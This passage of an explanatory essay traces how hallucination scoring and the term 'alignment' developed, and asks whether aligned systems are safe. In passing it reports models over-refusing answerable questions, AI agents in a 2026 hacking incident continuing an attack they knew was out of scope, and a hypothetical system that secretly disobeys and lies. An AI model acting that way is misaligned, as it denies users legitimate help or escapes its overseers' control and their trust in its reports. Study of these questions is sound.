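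The hallucination rate has the opposite weakness, because a model can lower it by declining to answer almost every question. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate earlier in 2026, at 1%. Other tests measure excessive caution directly. *Know2Guess* (2026) mixes questions that a model should answer with ones that it should decline. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two models had the same knowledge score, 38.8%, but hallucination rates of 30% and 59%, because one declined more often. Three others, including GPT-5-Mini, declined about half of the questions or more.

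Combining accuracy and hallucination rate in one index can slightly penalise a correct answer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in the company's overall index, and avoiding hallucination 5%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 9. Its hallucination rate is 57% (12 of 21), and these results contribute 10.04 points to its index. If it then answers one of the declined questions correctly, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, to 60% (12 of 20), and the contribution falls to 10.00.

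The company also runs a test of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, in which a single material hallucination reduces a task's score to zero. This scoring discourages invented details in otherwise good work, but it does not reward a model for declining a task, because unfinished work also scores zero.

### The word or the scoring habit

The argument about guessing does not depend on the word "hallucination". Kalai and colleagues avoid defining it and analyse an abstract set of errors instead. If everyone called these errors "mistakes", a guess with a 30% chance of being right would still earn 0.3 points on average. Many of the benchmarks the researchers criticise test mathematics, programming or general knowledge, and their builders borrowed the scoring from human exams.

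The names of the four older tests do not predict how they treat abstention either. TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, which were built to measure truthfulness and factuality, both distinguish declining to answer from answering wrongly. HaluEval and SHROOM, which have hallucination in their names, do not make this distinction because they test whether models can detect hallucinations.

The word "hallucination" may have had a smaller effect by making hallucination look like a separate problem with its own tests, which developers could run without changing how they scored everything else. Kalai and colleagues describe this division between hallucination tests and other tests, and cite Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to become widely used. But building specialised tests is easier than agreeing on new rules for established ones, so the division could have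 arisen whatever the problem was called.

AA-Omniscience offers a partial comparison because its builders kept the word "hallucination" but changed the scoring, citing Kalai and colleagues as a reason. Artificial Analysis later added the test to its main index when it dropped MMLU-Pro and two others, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as an example of a knowledgeable model with a high hallucination rate. A year later, two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rates. Google may have been responding to the new scoring, but customer complaints would also have given it a reason to train its models to decline to answer.

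## How "alignment" replaced "Friendly AI" and acquired several meanings

A small group of people chose the term "alignment", whereas "hallucination" spread without anyone deciding that it should. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very capable AI, had called its subject "Friendly AI" since 2001. Its researchers replaced that name with "alignment" in their drafts within four weeks in the autumn of 2014. By 2022, much larger groups of researchers were using "alignment" for training chatbots on people's ratings, which was not part of MIRI's plans.

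### Friendly AI and an early paper on "value alignment"

In April 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, announced a long draft on "Friendly AI" by email. He finished it that June as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals.

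Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean outward behaviour that people would roughly call friendly, whatever went on inside the system. He admitted that twenty futurists would describe such behaviour in twenty different ways, but thought that facts could settle some of the disagreement. As an example, he imagined a planet where two political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side was safer. This works only when people share the underlying goal, and Yudkowsky wrote that he had trouble finding a real dispute that clear-cut.

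He also ruled out any approach to Friendly AI that depended on the system having limited intelligence or believing false information, because such methods would fail in the long run. He thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain the system by force either.

The phrase "value alignment" was in print a year later. Shapiro and Schachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, started from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which someone delegates work to an agent with different aims and has to supply the right incentives. In their version, the agent is a machine with a limited range of perceptions and actions, so it and its user do not represent the problem in the same terms. They identified conditions that trust between the two requires and proved that these can always be created, by showing how. The paper received little attention and had 18 citations when David Dalrymple,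 an AI researcher who writes as davidad, looked it up many years later.

### Russell's essay and MIRI's agenda

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, used the word "aligned" publicly in November 2014. He was replying to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a talk published on the website Edge in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared fears of an AI takeover to religious superstition. Russell argued that machines could be dangerous without becoming conscious, because a system that makes very good decisions will pursue whatever utility function (a formula that scores outcomes) its designer specifies, and that function may not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race".

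Russell argued mathematically that if a system can influence n variables but its score depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in the score discourages this. For example, suppose a program schedules a city's buses solely to minimise passengers' waiting time. If cutting the drivers' rest by a minute saves one passenger one second, the program will make the cut, and it will continue until the drivers have no rest left. Russell wanted AI researchers to change their goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and called this task the value alignment problem.

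MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced the report *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) on 23 December 2014. Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They set out three challenges: making an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that the agent helps its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes.

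Four of the agenda's six research topics belonged to the first challenge and would have mattered for almost any goal, good or bad. One problem concerned an agent whose goal is to produce diamond, defined as a particular arrangement of atoms. The agent would need a way to identify diamond even if its model of the world described quantum physics instead of atoms. The definition of "aligned" mentioned benefit to people, but most of the proposed work was about whether anyone could make a powerful system pursue a chosen goal at all.

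### Two accounts of who chose the word

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote in the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined* that he believed Russell had suggested the word to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly as the field's name. He found "Friendly AI" in drafts of the agenda on 23 October and "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI left out Russell's "value" because it did not want readers to think that teaching an AI human values was the whole problem. In a later account, Bensinger added that both MIRI and Russell wanted a new name because the field was becoming respectable, and that both disliked "the control problem", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term.

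Dalrymple reconstructed the history from public documents instead. In his version, Bensinger took the word from Russell's November essay, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and the researcher Paul Christiano used it in 2016. Dalrymple left open whether the 2002 paper had influenced Russell.

The dates support Bensinger's order of events. Lanier's talk is dated 14 November, so MIRI would have had less than a week to change its drafts if it had taken the word from Russell's reply. MIRI's drafts had also used phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" before the switch, so the adjective was already familiar there. Another participant in the thread asked Russell in person and reported that he denied coining the name. His denial is compatible with both accounts, since he could have passed on a word he did not invent.

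Bensinger's longer account is less certain. He asked readers to take it with a grain of salt because Nate Soares had skimmed it and said it did not "quite line up with my recollections" but might be better than nothing. Soares's doubt matters because he co-wrote the agenda, but he did not specify which parts he remembered differently.

That account's most important claim is that Russell and MIRI gave the word different meanings from the start without realising it. Russell used it to mean building AI systems that have good goals and defer to people. MIRI used it to mean getting good results by any technical means, including limiting a system's abilities or isolating it from the outside world ("boxing"). Bensinger traces MIRI's meaning to *Creating Friendly AI*, but the document only partly supports this. In it, Yudkowsky defined friendliness by behaviour, but he excluded methods that depend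 on keeping the system unintelligent and would not rely on confinement. MIRI's meaning had probably widened by 2014.

The meaning had soon changed again. According to Bensinger, when MIRI released an agenda on machine learning in July 2016, "aligned" was shorthand for being aligned with the operators' interests. The agenda (Taylor et al., 2016) covered eight research areas, some about giving a system the right objective and others about avoiding disaster when the objective is slightly wrong. Taylor et al. acknowledged that the line between them can be blurry, because people also value being protected from programmers' mistakes.

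### Christiano's narrower definition

Christiano, then at OpenAI, had been writing about "AI control". He switched to "alignment" and renamed his blog in 2017 after Bensinger objected to the older term. In April 2018 he published a definition that many researchers still use: an AI system A is aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do".

Christiano's definition covers an assistant's motives but not its competence. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted, even though it was mistaken about what that was. Knowing the operator's tastes better would make it more useful without making it more aligned. His definition also excludes boxing, which is a way of coping with a badly motivated system rather than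 preventing one, and working out what is morally right.

Christiano called his own definition "extremely imprecise". It is hard to say what an AI system is "trying" to do, even when its training objective is known. He pointed out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but most people are not trying to achieve that. He found the phrase "what H wants" even more troublesome.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defended the division between motivation and competence. He argued that a well-motivated but incompetent system will make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction than a competent system with the wrong motives. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had long taken part in these debates, objected that the narrow definition moved urgent problems out of alignment. For instance, people might need help to understand their own values, or protection from AI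 systems that manipulate those values. Dai felt that merely using Christiano's definition implied agreement that these problems mattered less.

Christiano partly conceded. His post had called the excluded problems "much less urgent", and he now wrote that he should have left that remark out, because it is bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research. The exchange shows that people involved in defining "alignment" believed the definition could influence what others worked on. It does not show that anyone changed projects as a result, and Christiano thought that nearly all of MIRI's work fitted his definition in practice.

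By then the word was spreading. Shah started a newsletter on alignment in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, opened that July. Wikipedia's editors adopted the word in April 2020 when they renamed a section on "motivation control", and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October. People still did not agree on what the word meant. *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018) found no single accepted definition, although Christiano's had gained a fair amount of support.

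Dalrymple concluded that almost every current use of "AI alignment" descends at least partly from MIRI, though "at least partly" makes the claim hard to refute. DeepMind researchers who took up the "agent alignment problem" in November 2018 credited Russell, Soares and Christiano, among many others. Russell moved on to "provably beneficial AI" and then, in the subtitle of his 2019 book, to "the problem of control". If Bensinger remembers correctly, that is close to the name Russell had wanted to avoid five years earlier.

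### Four senses and one harmful order

Bensinger later proposed that people should simply accept that "alignment" is ambiguous. He distinguished three projects, and Russell's makes a fourth.

- **Intent alignment** is Christiano's sense: the system tries to do what its operator wants. Christiano was using this longer name by the time of an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021).
- **Safe completion of a few hard tasks** means that a system reliably carries out a small number of very difficult jobs, without unwanted side effects, in order to end the period of acute danger from AI. MIRI's test case was making two strawberries that are identical down to the level of their cells, without causing anything strange to happen along the way.
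- **Making the whole future go well** means that AI systems work out what a good future would be and bring it about. Yudkowsky's proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", was to work out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, and to combine the results fairly.
- **Value alignment**, in Russell's sense, means that the objective a system pursues agrees with the values of the human race.

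Russell did not want machines to acquire human tastes. In another essay for Edge, he described a household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning and learns that the owner wants coffee, but does not come to want coffee itself. He has had to repeat the point. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels reports that Russell considered one of Gardels's earlier essays a strawman of what alignment means to the people who work on it.

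To see how far the senses differ, suppose a factory owner orders an AI system to pour waste solvent into a river at night and keep it secret. The system does exactly that. People in a village downstream fall ill, and the owner, who expected this, is satisfied.

| Sense | Is the system aligned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Yes | It tried to do what its operator wanted |
| A few hard tasks | Only in its reliability | It did the job as ordered, but the job does nothing to reduce the danger from AI |
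| The whole future | No | It made the future worse |
| Russell's value alignment | No | The villagers' values count as well as the owner's |

MIRI's 2014 definition would also seem to exclude the system, because poisoning a village is not a beneficial goal. Christiano nevertheless regarded that definition as basically the same as his own, because doing what the operator wants is one example of a beneficial goal. That is reasonable for most operators, but when the operator wants to poison a village, the two definitions agree only if everything an operator wants counts as beneficial.

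Russell's sense gives a clear answer only if researchers stick to it. *The Value Alignment Problems Problem* (2017) reports that people in AI, when pressed on what "value-aligned" meant, typically replied "the user's values". Under that meaning, the system counts as aligned. *Value Alignment* (Hu, 2026), a Stanford lecture, covers the same difficulty. It starts with what users intend, what they prefer and what is in their best interest, then points out that all three leave out everyone else and adds an interpretation in which an aligned system does what is morally right.

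Even intent alignment becomes uncertain if the order is less explicit. Suppose the owner only asked the system to get rid of the solvent as cheaply as possible, and the system dumped it in the river. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an "intention" can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result that the user would have endorsed. An owner facing prosecution has an obvious reason to insist on the last of these. The paper therefore recommends fixing the target in advance, so that nobody can reconstruct it from the outcome.

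The same paper describes recent definitions from OpenAI and the evaluator METR that count unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment, even if it does no harm. By these definitions, a system that ignored the factory owner, secretly sent the solvent to a licensed treatment plant and lied about it would be misaligned, although the villagers would be much better off. It is a separate question whether the obedient system should be called safe.

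### How the word came to mean preference training

Preference training is convenient for intent alignment because what the operator wants is hard to measure, and a rater's choice between two answers is an easily recorded substitute.

Preference training came to be called alignment in stages. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, whose title does not mention alignment. In 2018 DeepMind researchers asked how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions, and called this the agent alignment problem. They proposed to solve it through preference training with a reward model.

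Language-model researchers completed the connection. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) identifies four papers, each with more than 1,000 citations, that strongly influenced the definition of technical alignment. One is the 2017 paper, and the other three are about language models: *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022).

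Only one of the four titles contains the word "alignment". The others name the technique or the behaviour that the researchers wanted, so the word became a heading for work that people could describe without it. The word is also unlikely to have inspired the method, because Christiano was already working on the problem when he called it "AI control". Preference training may have come largely from concern about that problem and hardly at all from its later name.

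The word still came to cover more systems. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein had reserved "aligned" for systems smarter than people. Seven years later a research team studied alignment in an ordinary language assistant, using raters' judgments as a proxy for human interests. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023) compares "alignment" to political slogans that unite people because nobody spells out what they mean. According to the paper, such a term survives only while it stays abstract. That prediction looks doubtful, because researchers who collect ratings have to make the goal concrete by telling raters what to prefer, and the word has become more popular as they have done so.

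### Complaints about dilution

Some people who worry about extinction think this use made the word meaningless. One of them wrote that the goal of alignment is that AI does not kill everyone. This critic complained that OpenAI was using the term for getting a GPT model to understand and follow instructions better, which the critic considered ordinary capability research.

Christiano replied that alignment had never meant avoiding extinction. Russell had defined it as matching human values, MIRI as pursuing beneficial goals, and Christiano as trying to do what the operator wants. All three definitions are broader than avoiding extinction. He denied that one community had used the term purely and clearly until others corrupted it. He wrote that the community had been bad at defining its terms and had been "smuggling complicated empirical claims into proposed 'definitions'".

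He was thinking particularly of Yudkowsky's definition, under which alignment covers all research on how to develop advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes. Almost every researcher believes their work contributes to good outcomes, so almost everyone could claim to work on alignment, including people who make models more capable. Christiano thought people who defined the word so broadly could hardly object when others applied it to chatbots. Bensinger explains that MIRI wanted a broad definition because a narrow one might lead researchers to neglect a useful technique just for not counting as alignment.

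The documents support Christiano on what people wrote, but his critics have a better case about what people meant. His undated note on grants, *AI alignment topics*, defines alignment broadly, as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests", but he wanted the money to go mostly to work on existential risk rather than short-term problems. His opponent eventually conceded that the term had never referred only to extinction, but maintained that discussions among his peers had usually been about it.

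Christiano distinguished training that helps a chatbot understand instructions better, which improves its capability, from training that makes it follow instructions it already understands, which improves its alignment. A single round of preference training can do both, and researchers cannot tell from a higher rating which of the two has improved.

In February 2024 Peli Grietzer and Tushita Jha, then at the AI Objectives Institute, argued that there was no single alignment problem to quarrel over. They listed six problems that at least some people called by that name:

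1. preventing AI agents from taking over
2. making AI systems' reasoning intelligible to people
3. making systems good at tasks as specified
4. protecting human agency
5. teaching AI agents what people value
6. ensuring good long-term results for society

Grietzer and Jha wrote that many mainstream researchers treat progress on specified tasks as alignment work, while people who fear an AI takeover reject it as safetywashing, meaning capability research presented as safety research. They wanted both sides to explain how they think progress on one problem affects the other, since the shared word lets them skip that step. A reader objected that broad labels are useful. Someone who studies "ethics", for example, might be designing rules for organ donation or asking whether moral claims can be true, but the label still conveys something. This is a good defence of "alignment" as the name of a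 field, but it doesn't clarify what someone means by calling a particular model "aligned".

### Counting papers on alignment

Counts of the word "alignment" alone are almost useless. *Alignment*, a 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, gives counts of the word in academic literature, and counts of "results" as a rough check on how much the whole collection grew. The last column is calculated from the other two.

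| Years | "alignment" | "results" | "alignment" per 100 "results" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | 1,080,000 | 856,000 | 126 |
| 2010–2014 | 1,220,000 | 760,000 | 161 |
| 2015–2019 | 1,200,000 | 1,260,000 | 95 |
| 2020–2024 | 967,000 | 1,800,000 | 54 |

By this measure, "alignment" became rarer during the years when AI researchers took it up. Papers about aligning genetic sequences or engineering parts far outnumber those about AI. The check is also shaky, because it implies that fewer papers contained "results" in 2010–2014 than in the five years before.

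Reviews of selected papers are more informative. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) screened the literature and read 85 papers in full. Most of them develop methods or propose ways of thinking about the problem. Substantial publication began around 2015 and has generally increased since, which fits the idea that Russell's and MIRI's new name drew researchers in. But papers on "value alignment" would also have appeared around then if researchers had merely relabelled what they were doing, because earlier work on the same problem went by other names. Bostrom's widely read book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, could also have attracted researchers whatever the field was called.

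*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) divides recent alignment literature by approach. By 2025, "general alignment" made up 82.9% of alignment publications. The paper links this to the field's focus on optimising a single score, as preference training usually does. The remaining papers deal with conflicts between objectives, disagreements between people, or cases where a system should ask for clarification. Their numbers grew roughly three- to fourfold between 2022 and 2025.

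These categories come from keyword searches, which have the same weaknesses here as they do for "hallucination". A paper counts towards the group on conflicting objectives if it mentions "Pareto Optimal" or "Constrained Optimization" along with large language models, so a study of how to run a model cheaply could be included. The searches for the smaller groups also require a mention of language models, which excludes most work of the kind MIRI proposed in 2014. The figures distinguish between approaches to training a chatbot, but not between intent alignment, Russell's value alignment and the attempt to secure the whole future.

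*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) sorted papers on language processing by what their authors were trying to align. Safety was by far the most common target. Culture, demographic groups, and bias and fairness were moderately common, and many other targets, such as humour and verbosity, appeared in only a few papers each. The study also found that some papers used the same keywords with different meanings, so better search terms would not fully separate them.

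Conferences have begun to organise research under the word "alignment". The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which had published the little-noticed report of 2002, invited papers for a special track on AI alignment at its 2026 conference. The call lists value alignment and the control of superintelligence, as well as security, interpretability and governance. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* recommends that conferences divide such tracks into subareas, each with its own reviewers, and that authors state which system they are aligning and how they measure success. This information would make it possible to count how many papers use each meaning of the word.

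## Whether an aligned system is a safe one

The system that secretly poured a factory owner's solvent into a river was aligned in the narrow sense, because it tried to do what its operator wanted, but it was not safe for the village downstream. People who expect alignment to make AI safe rely on four premises, often without stating them:

1. The people whose wishes a system follows do not want to cause serious harm.
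2. The system tries to do what they want.
3. The system is competent enough to avoid serious accidents.
4. If each system behaves well, using many of them in companies, markets and governments causes no serious harm either.

Intent alignment covers only the second premise, while broader senses of the word are meant to cover the first or the fourth as well. Some people also assume the converse, that a misaligned system must be unsafe. To test these assumptions, the table applies the four senses of alignment distinguished earlier to three cases.

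| Sense of alignment | Malicious operator: is an aligned system safe? | Very weak system: is a misaligned system unsafe? | Institutions: are aligned systems safe together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | No | No | No |
| A few hard tasks | No | No | No |
| Russell's value alignment | Yes, unless the operator deceives it | No | Only if it allows for joint effects |
| The whole future | Yes, by definition | No | Yes, by definition |

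### A malicious operator

Suppose a fraudster tells an AI system to write to pensioners, posing as their bank, and ask for their passwords. An intent-aligned system complies, so the first premise fails. A system that reliably completes a few hard tasks is no safer if a fraudster chooses the tasks. A system aligned in Russell's sense would refuse, because it would also consider the pensioners' values.

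However, the system can refuse only if it recognises the fraud. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a game-theoretic result that if a system cannot tell well-meaning users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the first group also helps the second. In the paper's hypothetical example, hackers have a target that runs on software they don't know. An assistant explains how the software is built, interprets its logs and adapts the hackers' existing code. An honest engineer might make any of these requests, but together the answers could enable the hackers to continue an attack they would otherwise have abandoned.

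A system aligned in Russell's sense would therefore be safe with an openly malicious operator, but not with one who lies well. A system aligned in the whole-future sense would be safe with both because that kind of alignment depends on results, but no system could achieve it without knowing who is lying.

### A system too weak to do harm

Suppose training has left a small model with the goal of copying itself onto other computers, but the model cannot write a working program. It is misaligned in all four senses but harmless. This case refutes the converse claim, that a safe system must be aligned, but none of the four premises. Under MIRI's broad use of "alignment" for a research field, the model's weakness could even count as a success if someone had limited its abilities on purpose.

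Safety that comes from a system's weakness lasts only while the system is weak, and many current systems no longer are. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* mentions a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, which METR classed as misalignment. The AI agents noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but carried on. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

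### Harm through institutions

Suppose thousands of assistants each help one resident write an objection to a building project. Every letter is honest and every resident is satisfied, but the planning office can no longer process the letters, because it relied on the time it takes to write one to limit how many arrived. No system disobeyed anyone or did anything wrong on its own, so the fourth premise fails.

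A more familiar example is predictive policing, in which a program sends patrols to districts with more recorded crime. The patrols then record more crime there, so the program sends even more patrols. Researchers have shown that this loop can run out of control even if police accurately record crime in the districts they patrol. A defender of alignment could reply that the designers gave this program a bad objective. That reply is harder to make about the letters, because each assistant had a good objective.

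In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the AI researcher David Krueger warns that AI systems might end up aligned with institutions, such as companies, that care about profit rather than people. A small group could also use obedient systems to seize power. In an earlier talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023), Krueger argued that companies will invest too little in safety because it is expensive and a common good. A company that keeps a person in charge of every decision bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit.

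Some experimental evidence suggests that good behaviour does not carry over from one system to a group. In one study cited in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, organisations of several AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria, although developers had trained the underlying models to follow an ethical constitution. The paper concedes that none of the studies it cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies therefore show that today's safety training does not reliably extend to groups, but leave open whether perfect alignment would.

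A defender might also object that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes rather than problems like overloaded planning offices. The paper replies that nobody can identify every route to catastrophe in advance, because small changes in a complex society can have large effects. That is true, but the same difficulty applies equally to the paper's own remedy of making institutions more resilient.

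### What safety engineers mean by safety

Engineers who assess aircraft, railways and chemical plants have long separated what a system is for from what it might damage. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report for the security company Trail of Bits, uses this distinction against the equation of alignment with safety:

1. A system requirement states what a system has to do to satisfy its designers' intent or its users' needs.
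2. Value alignment asks a system to match human goals and values, so it is one kind of system requirement.
3. Safety means preventing a system from harming people, property or the environment, including when it works exactly as specified.
4. Meeting the intent is therefore not evidence of safety.

Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car. A system requirement is that the car moves into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement is that it does not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement and still cause a crash. In the solvent case, "dispose of this cheaply" is a system requirement. An engineer would add a safety requirement that the system must never release solvent into a river, whoever gives the order.

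To find such rules, engineers list hazards (conditions that can lead to harm) and rate each by severity and likelihood. They also need to know where the system will operate, so developers of self-driving cars specify an "operational design domain", such as motorways in dry weather. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models have no such limits, and have too many possible uses for anyone to assess their safety as a whole.

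The argument refutes the inference that a system is safe because it does what we intended. But assessing safety still requires value judgments about which effects are harmful and how much harm is acceptable, and people disagree about these just as they disagree about what an aligned system should value. Alignment also matters to safety, because a capable system's goals are a potential hazard if it might deceive its inspectors or disable its own safeguards.

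### A proposal for safety without alignment

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, reject human values as a target. They argue that people disagree too much about morality, and that some human values would make little sense to beings that can copy and restart themselves. They also expect a system that keeps improving to get better at escaping any external constraint. They would instead base safety on rationality, which they think grows with the system's abilities.

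The plan relies on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must respect every agent's rights to freedom and well-being or contradict themselves. In 2019, two researchers checked a formal version of the argument with theorem-proving software. Kornai and colleagues hope to build systems that find the argument so compelling that they cannot depart from it. In the meantime, they would keep experimental systems in a sandbox that allows only theorem proving. The tasks would progress from understanding formulas, through word problems and ordinary mathematics, to moral reasoning. Kornai and colleagues expect a "safety dividend" rather than an "alignment tax" (performance lost for the sake of alignment), because more rational systems would be both more capable and safer.

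The proof checker confirmed that Gewirth's conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true or that a system which understands the proof will act on it. Kornai and colleagues call the second problem the cheesecake problem, after the thought "I know I shouldn't, but", and do not claim to have solved it. Their proposal is also closer to alignment than its title suggests, since a system that respects everyone's freedom and well-being would count as aligned in a broad sense. The target would be Gewirth's principle instead of people's stated wishes.

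### Whether anyone could verify alignment

Even if people agreed on a target, they would need a way to tell whether a system meets it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026) collects mathematical results on this question. Deciding whether a simple feed-forward network has a given alignment property for every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for all large cases. For systems that can run any program, the problem is undecidable, so no method can always give the right answer. Testing a finite number of inputs cannot settle the question either when the possible inputs are unlimited.

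The paper then argues that rare failures still matter when a system is widely used. If a system misbehaved once in a million uses and people used it ten million times a day (the figures are invented), it would misbehave about ten times a day. A single failure could also spread if the system were able to copy itself.

These results rule out a general procedure that could certify every system in every setting. They leave open, as the paper acknowledges, whether a particular system can be verified for a restricted use. Programmers already prove useful properties of particular programs, although the general problem is undecidable. Guaranteed Safe AI, a research proposal, would combine a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a program that checks the system against both. The paper objects that the guarantee would only be as good as the model of the world. "Not solvable" is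 therefore a fair description of alignment if the word means a once-and-for-all guarantee, but too strong if it means reducing risk.

Krueger calls this the assurance problem and thinks it may be much harder than alignment. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a company that calls its model aligned means only that the model is aligned as far as the company can tell. Krueger adds that no system has ever been perfectly aligned and that nobody knows how much alignment is enough in practice.

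Krueger also describes how the use of "alignment" and "safety" has shifted. "Alignment" began as the name for the hard technical part of preventing AI from destroying humanity. Some researchers now say they work on alignment to distance themselves from safety, which sounds alarmist to them, although a few years ago they might have said the reverse. Krueger attributes part of the change to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. It could translate the names of fruit if a user began a list of translations, but it didn't follow plain instructions. Getting a model to use the abilities it already had became a commercial problem, and "alignment" came to mean getting language models to do what people want. This newer meaning combines willingness and ability, which Christiano's definition keeps separate.

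Krueger says that all of these confusions make the situation look better than it is. That is true of the examples in the post, but the recent definitions from OpenAI and METR can make the situation look worse than it is, because they count unauthorised behaviour as misalignment even when it does no harm.

### The reply that alignment already includes good outcomes

One reply to all three cases is that they depend on a meaning of "alignment" that was never intended. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, described the problem as creating AI systems "such that running them is a good idea". Running the fraudster's obedient assistant is not a good idea, nor is filling an economy with systems that serve only their owners, so developers who produced such systems would not have solved alignment by this definition.

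The reply successfully defends the research field, since nobody can accuse a field of ignoring outcomes that its definition includes. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular model is safe. If "aligned" means that running the system produces good results, one must establish that it is safe before calling it aligned, so the label adds no evidence of safety. Yudkowsky also calls "good" a placeholder for complicated ideas still under debate, so the definition leaves open whose good counts.

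A later version of the same page uses an analogy that better suits the narrower sense, comparing alignment to pointing a rocket in a particular direction after building it. A rocket can go exactly where it is aimed and still do harm, for example if the target is a city. A reader who learns the word through this analogy could easily assume that aiming is the whole task.

### How much safety benchmarks depend on capability

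Developers mostly support claims of alignment and safety with benchmark scores. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether these scores measure anything beyond general ability. If not, a developer can use them for safetywashing, by passing off capability gains as safety progress. The main analysis covered 26 chat models:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled every test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
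2. They found the weighted combination of the tests on which the models differed most (the first principal component). It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores.
3. A model's capability score is the weighted sum Σ wⱼzⱼ, where zⱼ is its rescaled score on test j and wⱼ is that test's weight. The scores of the models they list range from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.
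4. They turned every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant safer, and compared its ranking of the models with the capability ranking. The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The researchers treated anything below 0.4 as low.

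| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that a language model rates as helpful | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
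| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability, so developers could raise them by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and weapons knowledge, so greater capability did not make models safer overall.

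The choice of formula can matter as much as the topic. One common measure of how well a model is calibrated, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. Ren and colleagues explain the gap by splitting the Brier score into two parts:

average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

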